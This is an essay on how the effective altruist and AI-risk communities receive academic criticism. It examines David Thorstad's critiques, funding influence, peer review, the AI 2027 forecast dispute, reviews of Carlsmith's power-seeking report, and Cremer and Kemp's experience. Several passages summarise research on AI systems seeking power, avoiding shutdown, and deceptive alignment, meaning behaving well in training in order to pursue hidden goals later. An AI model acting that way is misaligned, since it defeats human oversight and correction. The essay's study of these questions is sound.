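# Do the AI-risk and effective altruist communities engage adequately with academic critics?

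## The dispute and what adequate engagement would mean

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. It grew up around a group of Oxford philosophers around 2010, and its early followers gave mostly to global health charities, such as those that hand out malaria nets. Many of them later also adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority or, in strong forms, the most important one. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them think artificial intelligence is the largest such risk this century.

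Two groups that overlap with EA share that worry. The rationalists are the community around the website LessWrong, where many arguments about dangerous AI first appeared. The AI-risk community is the wider set of researchers, writers and funders who believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Part of it began at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute for almost two decades. The institute closed in 2024 after what it called "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*.

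Much of the community's writing appears outside academic journals. People post it on LessWrong or on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, where anyone can post and readers vote. Funders also publish reports. Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder in the field, published Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, one of the leading statements of the case for AI risk.

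A few donors pay for much of the research on AI safety and also for the places where people argue about it. Coefficient Giving (2025), which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, put the total it had directed since 2014 at more than $4 billion, working closely with the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the money went to areas including global health, animal rights, AI safety and the EA community itself. Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, estimated that about $180 million went to AI safety in 2024, some $136 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Another regular source is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), whose largest donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its recommendations for one 2023 round included $410,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and alongside them it announced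 $126,000 for the team that runs the EA Forum.

Some academics complain that claims about AI catastrophe come from this small circle of funders, forums and admired writers, and that outside experts seldom test them. Defenders answer that few movements read, fund and reply to so much criticism of themselves, and one philosopher has made both the complaint and the defence.

### Kinds of academic critic

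Academic critics differ in how much they share with the movement. Some philosophers accept its general way of reasoning, with explicit premises, probabilities and expected values, but argue that its conclusions do not follow. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) criticizes the argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power at humanity's expense because power helps with almost any goal. He separates three claims: that power would help to achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third implies catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that it does not follow from the other two, because agents have several goals at once. He writes that money would serve many of his purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with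 it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Someone who believes in AI risk can answer this objection without changing their way of reasoning, by giving a reason to expect AI systems to lack such scruples.

A second group consists of scholars of existential risk, such as Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who also want to prevent catastrophes but criticize how the movement studies them.

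Other academics reject its politics or its ethics. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, reviewing William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books, wrote that effective altruism tries to understand power only in order to align itself with it, and so "leaves everything just as it is". One participant in the EA Forum's *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* granted that the movement does not question the existing political system, but called it radical in other ways, such as its concern for all sentient beings. Leif Wenar of Stanford went further in Wired in 2024, after a court sentenced the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried for fraud. Wenar wanted Bankman-Fried's philosophy to be judged too. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, counted Wenar's essay among two "mighty takedowns" of the movement,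 yet found Richard Pettigrew's criticism of it "rather sensible". Pettigrew is not a loyalist, though, and has also published a paper asking whether longtermists should recommend hastening extinction, so the same critic can make more than one kind of argument.

Sorting the criticisms by what each critic shares with the movement helps show what a good answer could look like. If Thorstad is right about power-seeking, effective altruists should, by their own standards, change their estimates. Srinivasan asks them to adopt different standards, so even a fair hearing may end in disagreement. Carleton University's *What can the philanthropic sector take from the downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* instead sorts the criticisms by target, into those aimed at the movement's philosophical foundations, its analytical methods and its effects.

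### Thorstad's charge and his praise

Thorstad finished a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard in May 2020 and joined the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied how to do the most good, that July. He left for Vanderbilt University in August 2023, according to his CV. The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Thorstad also writes a blog, *Reflective Altruism*, formerly *Ineffective Altruism*, where he aims to use academic research to improve the effective altruism movement.

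In April 2023 he began a series there on the movement's "epistemics", its word for the practices that shape what a community believes. He sketched complaints about money, publication practices and deference, which he planned to argue in full later.

Thorstad argued that effective altruist spending on research buys prestige for a movement that relies more on blogs and forum posts than on scholarship, draws researchers toward topics because grants are available, and tilts published opinion toward the opinions of funders. His examples were the research institutes that effective altruists had established at Oxford and Cambridge, $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium, and $1.5 million for short arguments about the risks of AI. Some scholars may flatter their donors, but donors will have the same effect if they simply reward work that resonates with them.

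He complained that much of the movement's work is published without review by an independent expert who could reject it. He wrote that when EA organisations do commission reviews, the reviewers often share the movement's outlook and cannot alter the text. He added that the movement's authors often cite other informal work instead of scholarly books and articles, which can make the views of a small network of like-minded writers look like a consensus.

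Deference means adopting a belief because a trusted person holds it, without weighing the arguments oneself. Thorstad granted that anyone can post on the EA Forum, but he thought readers were much more likely to believe a handful of celebrities. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and accused him of a record of bombastic and inaccurate predictions. Yudkowsky was then telling people that humanity had lost the battle for survival against AI, and the community took this claim seriously. Thorstad asked whether either Yudkowsky or the claim deserved to be taken seriously.

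The best evidence for the defence comes from Thorstad, who also made the charge. In the fourth part of *Getting it right*, his series on what effective altruists do well, he says that they often do "a remarkably good job" of engaging with their critics. He mentions reviews of a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that appeared in September 2025, so he wrote the post at least two years and five months after the charge. He first cites his own experience. At least 115 posts on the EA Forum have discussed his work, and several of them evaluate his arguments critically. Effective altruists often invite him to speak, listen, and come up afterwards to continue the discussion. The funding site Manifund paid for his blog, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund pays for his research. He also cites reading groups on hostile books, replies to other critics and prize contests for criticism, and admits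 that he does not do half as much to encourage criticism of his own views.

Thorstad's case for engagement draws on *The Enigma of Reason*, in which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reason largely to win arguments. A person reasoning alone tends to find support for what she already believes. A group can do better, because one member may find the right answer and argue for it, and the others can often recognise a good argument even if they could not have produced it. This requires members who really differ and who can disagree in public. A group of like-minded people will instead talk itself into more extreme and more confident versions of its starting view. Thorstad therefore asks for sustained and genuine engagement, since a movement that merely tolerates its critics gets none of this benefit.

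He does not seem to have changed his mind between the two posts. When the blog still had its old name, he was already writing that effective altruists received criticism more openly than many other communities he belonged to. In a single conversation in October 2025, he told Haimes both that the movement is "uniquely interested" in listening to people who think it is wrong and that large funders can move a small field until everybody in it says what the funders want to hear. These views are compatible because the first is about how the movement receives criticism and the second is about how funding affects what people say.

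### Four tests of engagement

In its plainest sense, engagement means that people in the community read a critic's argument and publicly answer what it says, so that others can judge the answer. The 115 posts are good evidence that effective altruists discuss Thorstad, but the count does not show how many posts answer his arguments or how many were written by people who control a budget.

Vetting is a separate test, which a community passes when it submits its own claims to independent experts before relying on them. In peer review, those experts advise editors, who can reject the work or require changes. A commissioned review carries no such power, so it is a weaker form of vetting. Thorstad complained to Haimes that people often asked him to respond to forum posts, blog posts and Discord chats, when he wanted to respond to papers that had passed peer review. A community could answer every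 critic promptly in its comment threads and still fail this test if no outside expert ever examined the claims under discussion.

Dissent is safe when people who depend on the community for a salary, a grant or their friends can criticise it without losing them. Replying to outsiders shows little about this, because a movement could debate a visiting professor courteously and then quietly decline to renew the contract of a junior researcher who made the same points. Thorstad's case counts in the movement's favour, because he published criticism of longtermism while he held a post at the Global Priorities Institute. But he has also written that he was frightened at times, and he had the prospect of an academic career elsewhere.

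The last test, revision, is whether a community changes its beliefs or spending when a critic's argument succeeds. It is the hardest test to apply. A community can fail it even after asking for expert advice. Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of some of its better-known reports. Thorstad, who has refereed for the organisation several times, wrote on the EA Forum that not all the reviews were enthusiastic and that Open Philanthropy did not always act on them. This alone does not show that it failed the test, since a reviewer can be wrong.

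The same difficulty arises in a forum discussion of Thorstad's papers. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked whether any leading EA organisation or longtermist had properly answered Thorstad's case that they overrate the value of preventing extinction. Part of his case is that an intervention against one danger leaves the others in place. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, it could expect to survive only about four more centuries (0.8 divided by 0.2), so removing one danger would not secure the billions of years on which the largest estimates of that value depend. Mathers knew that people had discussed this in comments but wanted more, seeing little point in soliciting serious criticism and then mostly ignoring it.

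A commenter who knows Thorstad well replied that others had refuted every important argument in these papers before he wrote them, so that informed readers skimmed them, saw nothing new and moved on. Other participants in Mathers's thread disagreed with that at length. If the commenter is right, nobody owed Thorstad a revision. But the people who make the grants are then usually the judges of whether an objection to their grants has succeeded, and an outsider cannot tell a considered rejection from neglect unless they publish their reasons. A fair version of the test asks for one or the other: a changed estimate or budget, or a public explanation from those responsible for it. (Critics can be slow too. The same commenter had emailed Thorstad an objection in November, written again in February, and heard only that he was too busy to consider it.)

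*Getting it right* is mostly about replying to criticism and encouraging it. Thorstad says there that effective altruists have often heeded their internal critics, but he gives no example of a grant or an estimate that changed as a result. His April 2023 complaints are mostly about vetting and pressures on opinion. Neither focuses on whether criticism changes the movement's views or decisions. This matters on Mercier and Sperber's theory, because a group gains from argument only when its members move toward the better argument, so a movement that answered every critic without ever changing its views would not benefit.

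### What a grant to a critic shows

Thorstad's funding may be less simple evidence of openness than it first seems. In 2023 he asked Manifund for $1,000 to cover two years of web hosting and similar costs, and warned potential donors that if they thought near-term existential risk very high, "I might be among the worst people ever born". Within 12 hours he had $2,000. The donor, Austin Chen, wrote on the grant page, *Reflective Altruism*, that the work helps keep EA and longtermist causes honest, though he disagreed with much of it. Chen soon had doubts about the amount and said he might now give $1,000, but he did not take the rest back.

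A sum of $2,000 that included no salary is unlikely to influence anyone's opinions, but the larger sums are harder to dismiss. Thorstad told Haimes that money from effective altruists had paid for most of his Oxford postdoc, and that he has since had many similar grants. His CV also lists $40,000 and £20,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism for events he ran with colleagues.

His conclusions show little sign of influence from his funding. The Global Priorities Institute lists among its publications his papers against the singularity hypothesis, against the astronomical value of reducing existential risk, and against a broad scope for longtermism, the thesis the institute was best known for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose donors give heavily to groups that fear an AI takeover, funded his work against theorems that predict power-seeking. But funding did affect his choice of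 subject. He told Haimes that he took up longtermism because it came with the job. He had described this pull on research topics in 2023, and his own case shows that it can affect critics as well as believers.

How funders select critics is a bigger worry than bribery. Chen liked Thorstad partly because he is thoughtful and responds to feedback. Those are sensible reasons to fund someone, but they also favour critics who argue in the movement's own terms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour projects that excite at least one of its recommenders, even if the others are not enthusiastic. If it used that rule for Thorstad, one admirer could have been enough, and the grant would be little evidence of what the other recommenders thought of him.

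So the grants are both evidence of openness and a source of influence. They show that some funders will pay a capable opponent to keep opposing them, which is unusual and to their credit. They are much weaker evidence of openness to a critic like Wenar, who thinks the whole enterprise ruinous, or to an employee with nowhere else to work. When Thorstad praised the movement's openness, he added that he did not want to speak for critics who raise other kinds of objection or write from other positions.

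## Whether outside experts test the AI-risk arguments

### What journal review adds

In April 2023, Thorstad first complained that effective altruists publish too much without independent review, and in June he explained what he thought they were missing. Scholarly journals are independent of their authors, and their editors usually send a paper to at least two specialists before publishing it. These reviewers are anonymous, so they can be frank without fear of retaliation, and in many fields they do not know who wrote the paper. An author may have to revise several times to satisfy them before the editors decide whether to publish.

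Authors on the EA Forum and LessWrong publish first, and anyone can comment afterwards, whatever their expertise. Open Philanthropy's commissioned reviews were closer to academic peer review, but Thorstad thought they were much weaker. Report authors usually knew who their reviewers were. The reviewers knew that a foundation was paying them and that committed effective altruists would read their reviews, which gave them reasons to be kind. Thorstad had also never heard of Open Philanthropy scrapping a report after bad reviews.

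His evidence that journal review works is suggestive at best. He cited Li and Agha, who found that among projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health, those with better review scores produced more publications and citations. Card and DellaVigna found that papers referees rated more highly at four leading economics journals later received more citations. But citations measure whether other scholars use a paper, not whether it is right, and neither study compared referees with an open comment thread.

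Thorstad argues more persuasively that most readers can't check a technical claim themselves, so they need someone competent to have checked it. He gave his own work as an example, saying that a blog post took him about four hours and nobody vetted it, while a paper took about four months and went through intensive review.

### The quarrel over AI 2027

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the coding work of AI researchers and progress then speeds up dramatically. It came with five research appendices and code, and a video about it drew millions of views. The group had not submitted it to a journal. In June the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which criticized in detail the appendix that forecast when such systems would arrive.

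titotal also objected to how the *AI 2027* model projected growth in AI abilities. The evaluation group METR had estimated the length of tasks AI systems could complete, measured by the time a human would need, and found that it doubled at a roughly steady rate. In one version of the *AI 2027* model, each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T months, so the model reaches tasks of unlimited length by then, however short the tasks were at the start. titotal complained that the forecasters had not explained why they chose 10% and had attached no uncertainty to it, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

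The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as proof that claims about AI doom need traditional peer review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought this absurd. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote. The forecasters had published their model in detail, a capable critic had examined it, and they were correcting it.

The forecasters' conduct partly supports Mowshowitz. In the critique, titotal describes them as open and helpful, and Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked it for factual errors before publication. Afterwards, Lifland and Kokotajlo awarded titotal a $500 bounty, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and admitted that a graph they had publicised did not show a typical run of the model. They kept their main conclusion, that AI could plausibly match the best human coders by the end of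 2027.

However, titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wrote the critique only because the scenario kept spreading. Mowshowitz concluded that anyone who wants peer review should earn it by attracting readers. That is a poor rule, because the review arrives after most of the audience has read the original, and work that influences a few officials or donors without spreading widely may never be reviewed. A referee could have asked about the 10% beforehand. Still, a journal can take a year or more to publish a paper, which is a long wait for a forecast about the next two years. Paying a few independent modellers to examine the appendices for a month would have avoided most of that delay.

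Thorstad was harsher. He told Haimes that *AI 2027* came from serious people who could have done better, but that its arguments "really weren't there" when he looked closely at them.

### Where the main arguments appeared

*AI 2027* is a scenario and a forecast, so it may be a poor guide to how the community publishes its basic arguments. Three of those arguments have had very different histories.

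The oldest argument holds that an AI able to improve its own design would improve faster and faster, until it far exceeded human abilities. The statistician I. J. Good published this idea of an intelligence explosion in a scholarly volume in 1965, decades before LessWrong existed. David Chalmers defended it in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, and Bostrom in an Oxford University Press book in 2014. Thorstad replied in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. He told Haimes that when he began looking for an argument about AI catastrophe to criticise, around 2021, this was the only one with enough scholarly support to deserve a response, though he thought it was already losing popularity.

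The power-seeking argument has also moved into academic venues. Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 conference paper, and Bostrom in a 2012 journal article, that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither said much about power as such, and that later writers made it central. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of the claim in a 2021 paper at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. Carlsmith's statement of the argument began as a report for Open Philanthropy and became a chapter in a 2025 Oxford University Press volume that Thorstad co-edited.

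Critics of the AI-risk arguments have used both journals and forums. The philosopher Gallow wrote a critique during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. He posted a draft on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, asked for feedback, and then published the paper in *Philosophical Studies*. Gallow found that AI agents might favour keeping their options open, but argued that overpowering humanity could close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney concluded that the claim that AI agents would tend to seek power contains some truth but may not predict much, because one cannot always say which of an agent's options gives it more power. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, another critical paper, was discussed on LessWrong, where one of its authors agreed with readers that it challenged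 only the claim that a rational agent must preserve its goals.

Thorstad's objections to Turner's theorem show what close examination can add. The theorem concerns an agent that moves between states and values some more than others. Turner and colleagues shuffled those values among the states in every possible way and counted the results. In most arrangements, the agent did better by keeping more options open. Being shut down leaves an agent with no options, so they concluded that most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent could enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, so designers could easily remove the danger. If an intelligent agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland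 are much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

Thorstad's paper also contains a weaker argument. He argues that advanced systems would understand human values well enough to avoid monstrous plans. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone cancer to speed up research into a cure, and it refused. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act when pursuing a goal.

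The complaint about blogs best fits deceptive alignment, the worry that an AI system might behave well in training only so that it can pursue other goals later. Both believers and sceptics have done much of their arguing about it outside journals. Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the argument in a 2019 paper, which they posted online and serialised on the Alignment Forum. Richard Ngo and colleagues later included a version in a paper at ICLR, another peer-reviewed machine learning conference. But the best-known criticism of the argument, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope in 2024, appeared online without peer review.

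### When journals decline the debate

Some of the responsibility may lie with the journals. Thorstad wrote in the comments on *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog, that leading journals most often reject his papers on effective altruism because referees or editors think the views he attacks are too poor to deserve a reply. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems, which the Global Priorities Institute had issued as the working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The editor described the arguments Thorstad criticised as ranging from "silly napkin-math" to speculative metaphysics, and worried that publishing a takedown would make the arguments look more like science.

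If many editors think this way, the number of peer-reviewed critiques understates how much academics disagree, and it is harder to blame the AI-risk community for staying out of journals that would not take its arguments seriously. But one rejection letter is not enough evidence that the attitude is common, and Mathers doubted that it is. He noted in the same thread that Bostrom is cited more often than almost any referee Thorstad will have met, and that top journals regularly publish work on longtermism, including Thorstad's.

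Thorstad has not always received a response to his work, even when it appeared in a good journal. A reader of his review of the blog's work in 2024 complained that leading organisations had acknowledged his papers and then ignored them. The reader wanted Open Philanthropy or the careers charity 80,000 Hours to publish new calculations comparing longtermist projects with malaria nets, and had seen none. Thorstad told Haimes that his singularity paper had received a somewhat better response. He thought the research group Epoch AI had a model that supported the opposite conclusion, and he said some people at Open Philanthropy had tried to build others. More often, people told him that they had only ever meant something weaker, or that the case for AI risk did not need an intelligence explosion.

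Informal critics can also find problems that referees let through, as happened with one of Thorstad's published papers. It concludes that the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, is probably false. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected in a blog post that calling the hypothesis unlikely is not enough, because even a 1% chance that it is true could make reducing risk enormously valuable. After rereading the paper, Mathers agreed that it did not make clear that Thorstad was aware of this point, though he doubted that Thorstad had misunderstood it. Thorstad answered that academic readers know how uncertainty works and do not need reminding. He declined to give his own probability for the hypothesis, but he had argued in his post that it does not obviously deserve even 1%, and that anyone who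 gives it that much should argue for doing so. Chappell replied that Thorstad had misrepresented his post, and the two did not reach agreement.

### The reviews of Carlsmith and Cotra

Open Philanthropy's best-documented attempt at outside review was for Carlsmith's report, which he posted in April 2021 as a *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* and opened to comments from anyone. That December he published reviews that Open Philanthropy had solicited, with some of his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021). He later added two more reviews, for a total of twelve. An economist who studies AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that form.

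The reviewers included Thorstad and three other academic philosophers, Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace, along with an anonymous academic computer scientist. Several of the others, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Soares, belonged to the AI-risk community. The group was broader than Thorstad's general complaint about like-minded reviewers suggests, although he and Tarsney were then working at the Global Priorities Institute, which depended on effective altruist money.

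Carlsmith divided his argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened. He then multiplied the probabilities to get the risk of catastrophe by 2070. The reviewers did the same. The table compares his numbers with those of two reviewers, one who put the risk higher than he did and one who put it lower.

| Step | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
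|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build powerful AI agents | 65% | 75% | 77% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones | 40% | 0.1% | 75% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% | 30% | 90% |
| Humanity loses all its power as a result | 40% | 0.5% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% |
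| Overall risk by 2070 | 5% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that powerful AI agents would be feasible by 2070. He disagreed with Carlsmith most about whether safe agents would be hard to build and whether misaligned ones could permanently defeat humanity, and he asked for a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power. Kokotajlo's overall figure is higher than the product of his six numbers, which is about 44%. Like Soares, he worried that splitting a danger into many steps and multiplying their probabilities makes it look smaller than it is. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called the report clear and well reasoned but thought its 5% estimate was much too low, and put the risk above 77%. Carlsmith answered his comments point by point.

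Seven of the ten reviewers in the first batch gave a lower figure than Carlsmith. He nevertheless raised his own estimate to more than 10% about a year after the report, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary on the EA Forum. He did not necessarily ignore the reviews, since he may have found the pessimists' arguments better or been impressed by advances in AI. But without an account of how each review affected him, an outsider cannot tell what the reviews changed. They most clearly helped readers, who could see exactly where informed people disagreed. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect 21 more reviews from forecasters with strong records, and Carlsmith linked to these as well.

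Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy strongly influenced how the community thought about AI timelines, but it does not seem to have had a comparable set of published reviews. Cotra posted it as a draft on the Alignment Forum. She estimated when society could afford to train transformative AI by comparing the computation that training might need with biological quantities, or "anchors". One anchor was the computation a human brain performs, and the most demanding was all the computation animal brains performed over the course of evolution. She reasoned that if even that amount became affordable, researchers could in principle find intelligence by search, as evolution did.

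Jennifer Lin wrote the most prominent outside critique in 2022. She questioned whether scaling up the methods of the time would be enough to produce human-level AI. She also argued that evolution does not provide a safe upper limit, because nobody knew how to specify a set of possible designs that both contains a general intelligence and is practical to search. A judge in the EA criticism contest that Lin entered said her critique had made the evolutionary anchor less convincing. One commenter replied that engineers would not need to copy evolution literally, since they could skip most of it and set challenges that reward intelligence directly. This was a serious technical exchange, but it took place about two years after Cotra's report had begun to shape opinion.

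### Forecasters who would not converge

Written reviews rarely require anyone to resolve the disagreements experts raise in them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to address this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 80 experts on various threats and 89 "superforecasters", people who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier tournaments. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, and could win money for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

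After months of argument, both groups had barely changed their estimates and remained far apart. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. They spent eight weeks reading, talking to experts and questioning one another. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The institute found little sign that participants had misunderstood each other or had not made an effort. Disagreements about the next few years also explained only a small part of the gap. The sceptics expected change to come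 more slowly, but they gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%. The two groups also disagreed about how much evidence should be required to take an unprecedented danger seriously.

This is some of the best evidence that the AI-risk community will let outsiders seriously challenge its beliefs. Because eight weeks of organised discussion changed people's views so little, unchanged views after a critical paper do not prove that nobody read it.

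Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July of that year. These results are a reason to distrust the sceptics' estimates of how fast AI advances. They are weaker evidence about whether advanced AI will be dangerous, and the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. In 2025 it began regular surveys of a standing panel of experts on AI, which should give a longer record to judge by.

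### Paying for public review

An EA Forum post in May 2026 proposed that organisations that find journals too slow could pay for independent reviews themselves. A mathematician in the discussion supported outside review but doubted a commercial service that promised it within ten days. The mathematician had recently spent 10 to 15 hours reading a single paper properly, and said the whole review process usually took at least six months.

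The Unjournal, a nonprofit founded in 2023, chooses influential research, pays experts about $50 an hour to assess it, and publishes their reports and ratings, including a judgement of what level of journal the work deserves. Authors can reply. It says it has completed more than 55 sets of evaluations. In one case its reviewers found substantial problems in an unpublished analysis of water treatment that had helped persuade the charity evaluator GiveWell to support more than $145 million in grants. The authors revised the analysis, and GiveWell said the changes made it more confident in the programmes.

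The Unjournal would meet several of Thorstad's demands, because it selects the experts and readers can see whether the authors answered them. But its reviews often come after people have begun to rely on the work, and the reviewers cannot block publication. Much of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds the community whose research needs checking. The examples it highlights come mostly from global health and animal welfare, so the main arguments about AI catastrophe have yet to benefit much from its reviews.

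## Deference, funding and the cost of dissent

In any research field, colleagues do much of the testing. They know where the weak points are, but the testing works only if they are willing to point them out. Two existential-risk researchers made the best-known claim that people in their field were not free to do so.

### The reception of *Democratising Risk*

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that the study of existential risk rested on a narrow set of beliefs, which they called the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, which values the development of posthuman beings with richer lives than ours; total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being; and a strong form of longtermism. Together these imply an overwhelming duty to reach a technologically advanced future full of happy beings, and make any permanent failure to reach it an existential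 catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that, on Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if it had died in a nuclear war. They doubted many people would accept this. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and to give the public a say in what to do about the risks.

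Cremer was then at Bostrom's institute, and Kemp was at a Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded. By their count, Open Philanthropy had given Bostrom's institute more than $14 million. They were criticising a founder of their field and a worldview that they thought appealed to the field's main funders.

When the paper came out, Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that it was the most emotionally draining paper she and her co-author had ever written. It was in its 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. She said the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. Some reviewers told them that the field already welcomed criticism, then tried to stop the paper, mostly for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars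 said privately that criticising central figures could cost people money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. But many other effective altruists "exemplified the ideal", disagreeing respectfully and improving the arguments. Some thanked the two privately and said they would not have dared to write the paper.

Anyone can read the paper and the public replies to it, but the only evidence of the private warnings is Cremer and Kemp's word. Cremer has refused to name the people involved because she wants a debate about incentives, not individuals. That is a respectable reason, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the warnings were threats, friendly advice or expressions of a low opinion of the paper. She also admitted that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were warranted. Her account is fairly credible because it is specific and credits those who behaved well.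 However, it describes scholars who were afraid of funders and includes no case of a funder punishing anyone. Researchers can censor one another on a funder's behalf without the funder knowing.

Some forum users later questioned her account because Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become one of the movement's harshest critics, had worked with Kemp on an early draft, so colleagues might have objected to Torres rather than to criticism as such. Cremer, who posts on the forum as CarlaZoeC, replied that the people she had described knew nothing about that draft, and that the published paper was entirely different. She added that one reason for not writing it with Torres was that many effective altruists discounted anything with Torres's name on it. If she was right, the authors had to consider whose names would be on the paper as well as what it said.

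MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied publicly to Cremer's post. He wrote that it pained him to hear that people had discouraged the authors from publishing, and he offered to fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism, longtermism, or the practical conclusions people draw from them. He had only skimmed the paper, so he was responding to how colleagues had treated the authors, not to their arguments. Cremer later wrote that effective altruists had been kind to her since publication and that she hoped her example would encourage others.

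Her proposed reforms got less attention. She had called for breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers, making funding decisions transparent, giving ordinary members some control over grants, and paying for critical work. She later took a list of reforms to a meeting with MacAskill, then emailed him suggestions for testing some of them. He said he was busy and would forward the email to his team, and she heard nothing more. By her account, he did not say he had been wrong to give such measures a low priority until after FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022.

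Two of Cremer's ideas were partly put into practice, though not necessarily because of her. FTX's philanthropic fund let other people give away some of its money, which she welcomed, although she knew of no data on how well it worked. A 2022 contest paid for criticism of effective altruism. But funding for AI safety remained concentrated in Open Philanthropy.

### *Doing EA Better*

In January 2023, about ten effective altruists published a much longer complaint, *Doing EA Better*, under the name ConcernedEAs. Most of them worked on existential risk, and they stayed anonymous to protect their careers and their chances of funding. They had written most of the 20,000-word text before FTX collapsed.

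They took research on collective intelligence to show that a group reasons well when its members differ and can speak as equals. Effective altruists, they argued, had instead tried to recruit brilliant individuals and train them out of their biases. They said this had produced a movement full of young white men from comfortable Western families who had studied a few subjects at elite universities. Its organisations looked for "value-aligned" people, which in theory meant people who wanted to do good, but in practice meant people who accepted a set of views that included utilitarianism, longtermism and the techno-utopian approach. Members then deferred to the same few thinkers and relied on blog posts that no independent expert had reviewed.

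ConcernedEAs granted that the movement was "very open to shallow critiques", meaning small technical corrections in its own language. They thought it resisted deep critiques, which suggest that something basic is wrong, criticise powerful people, or sound political or like an outsider's work. In their view, money made this worse. Grantmakers knew one another and held similar opinions, so an applicant who admitted an unorthodox view to one of them might lose the chance of a grant from all of them. The group believed funders were sincere in saying they valued pluralism, but thought applicants would learn more from seeing who got the money.

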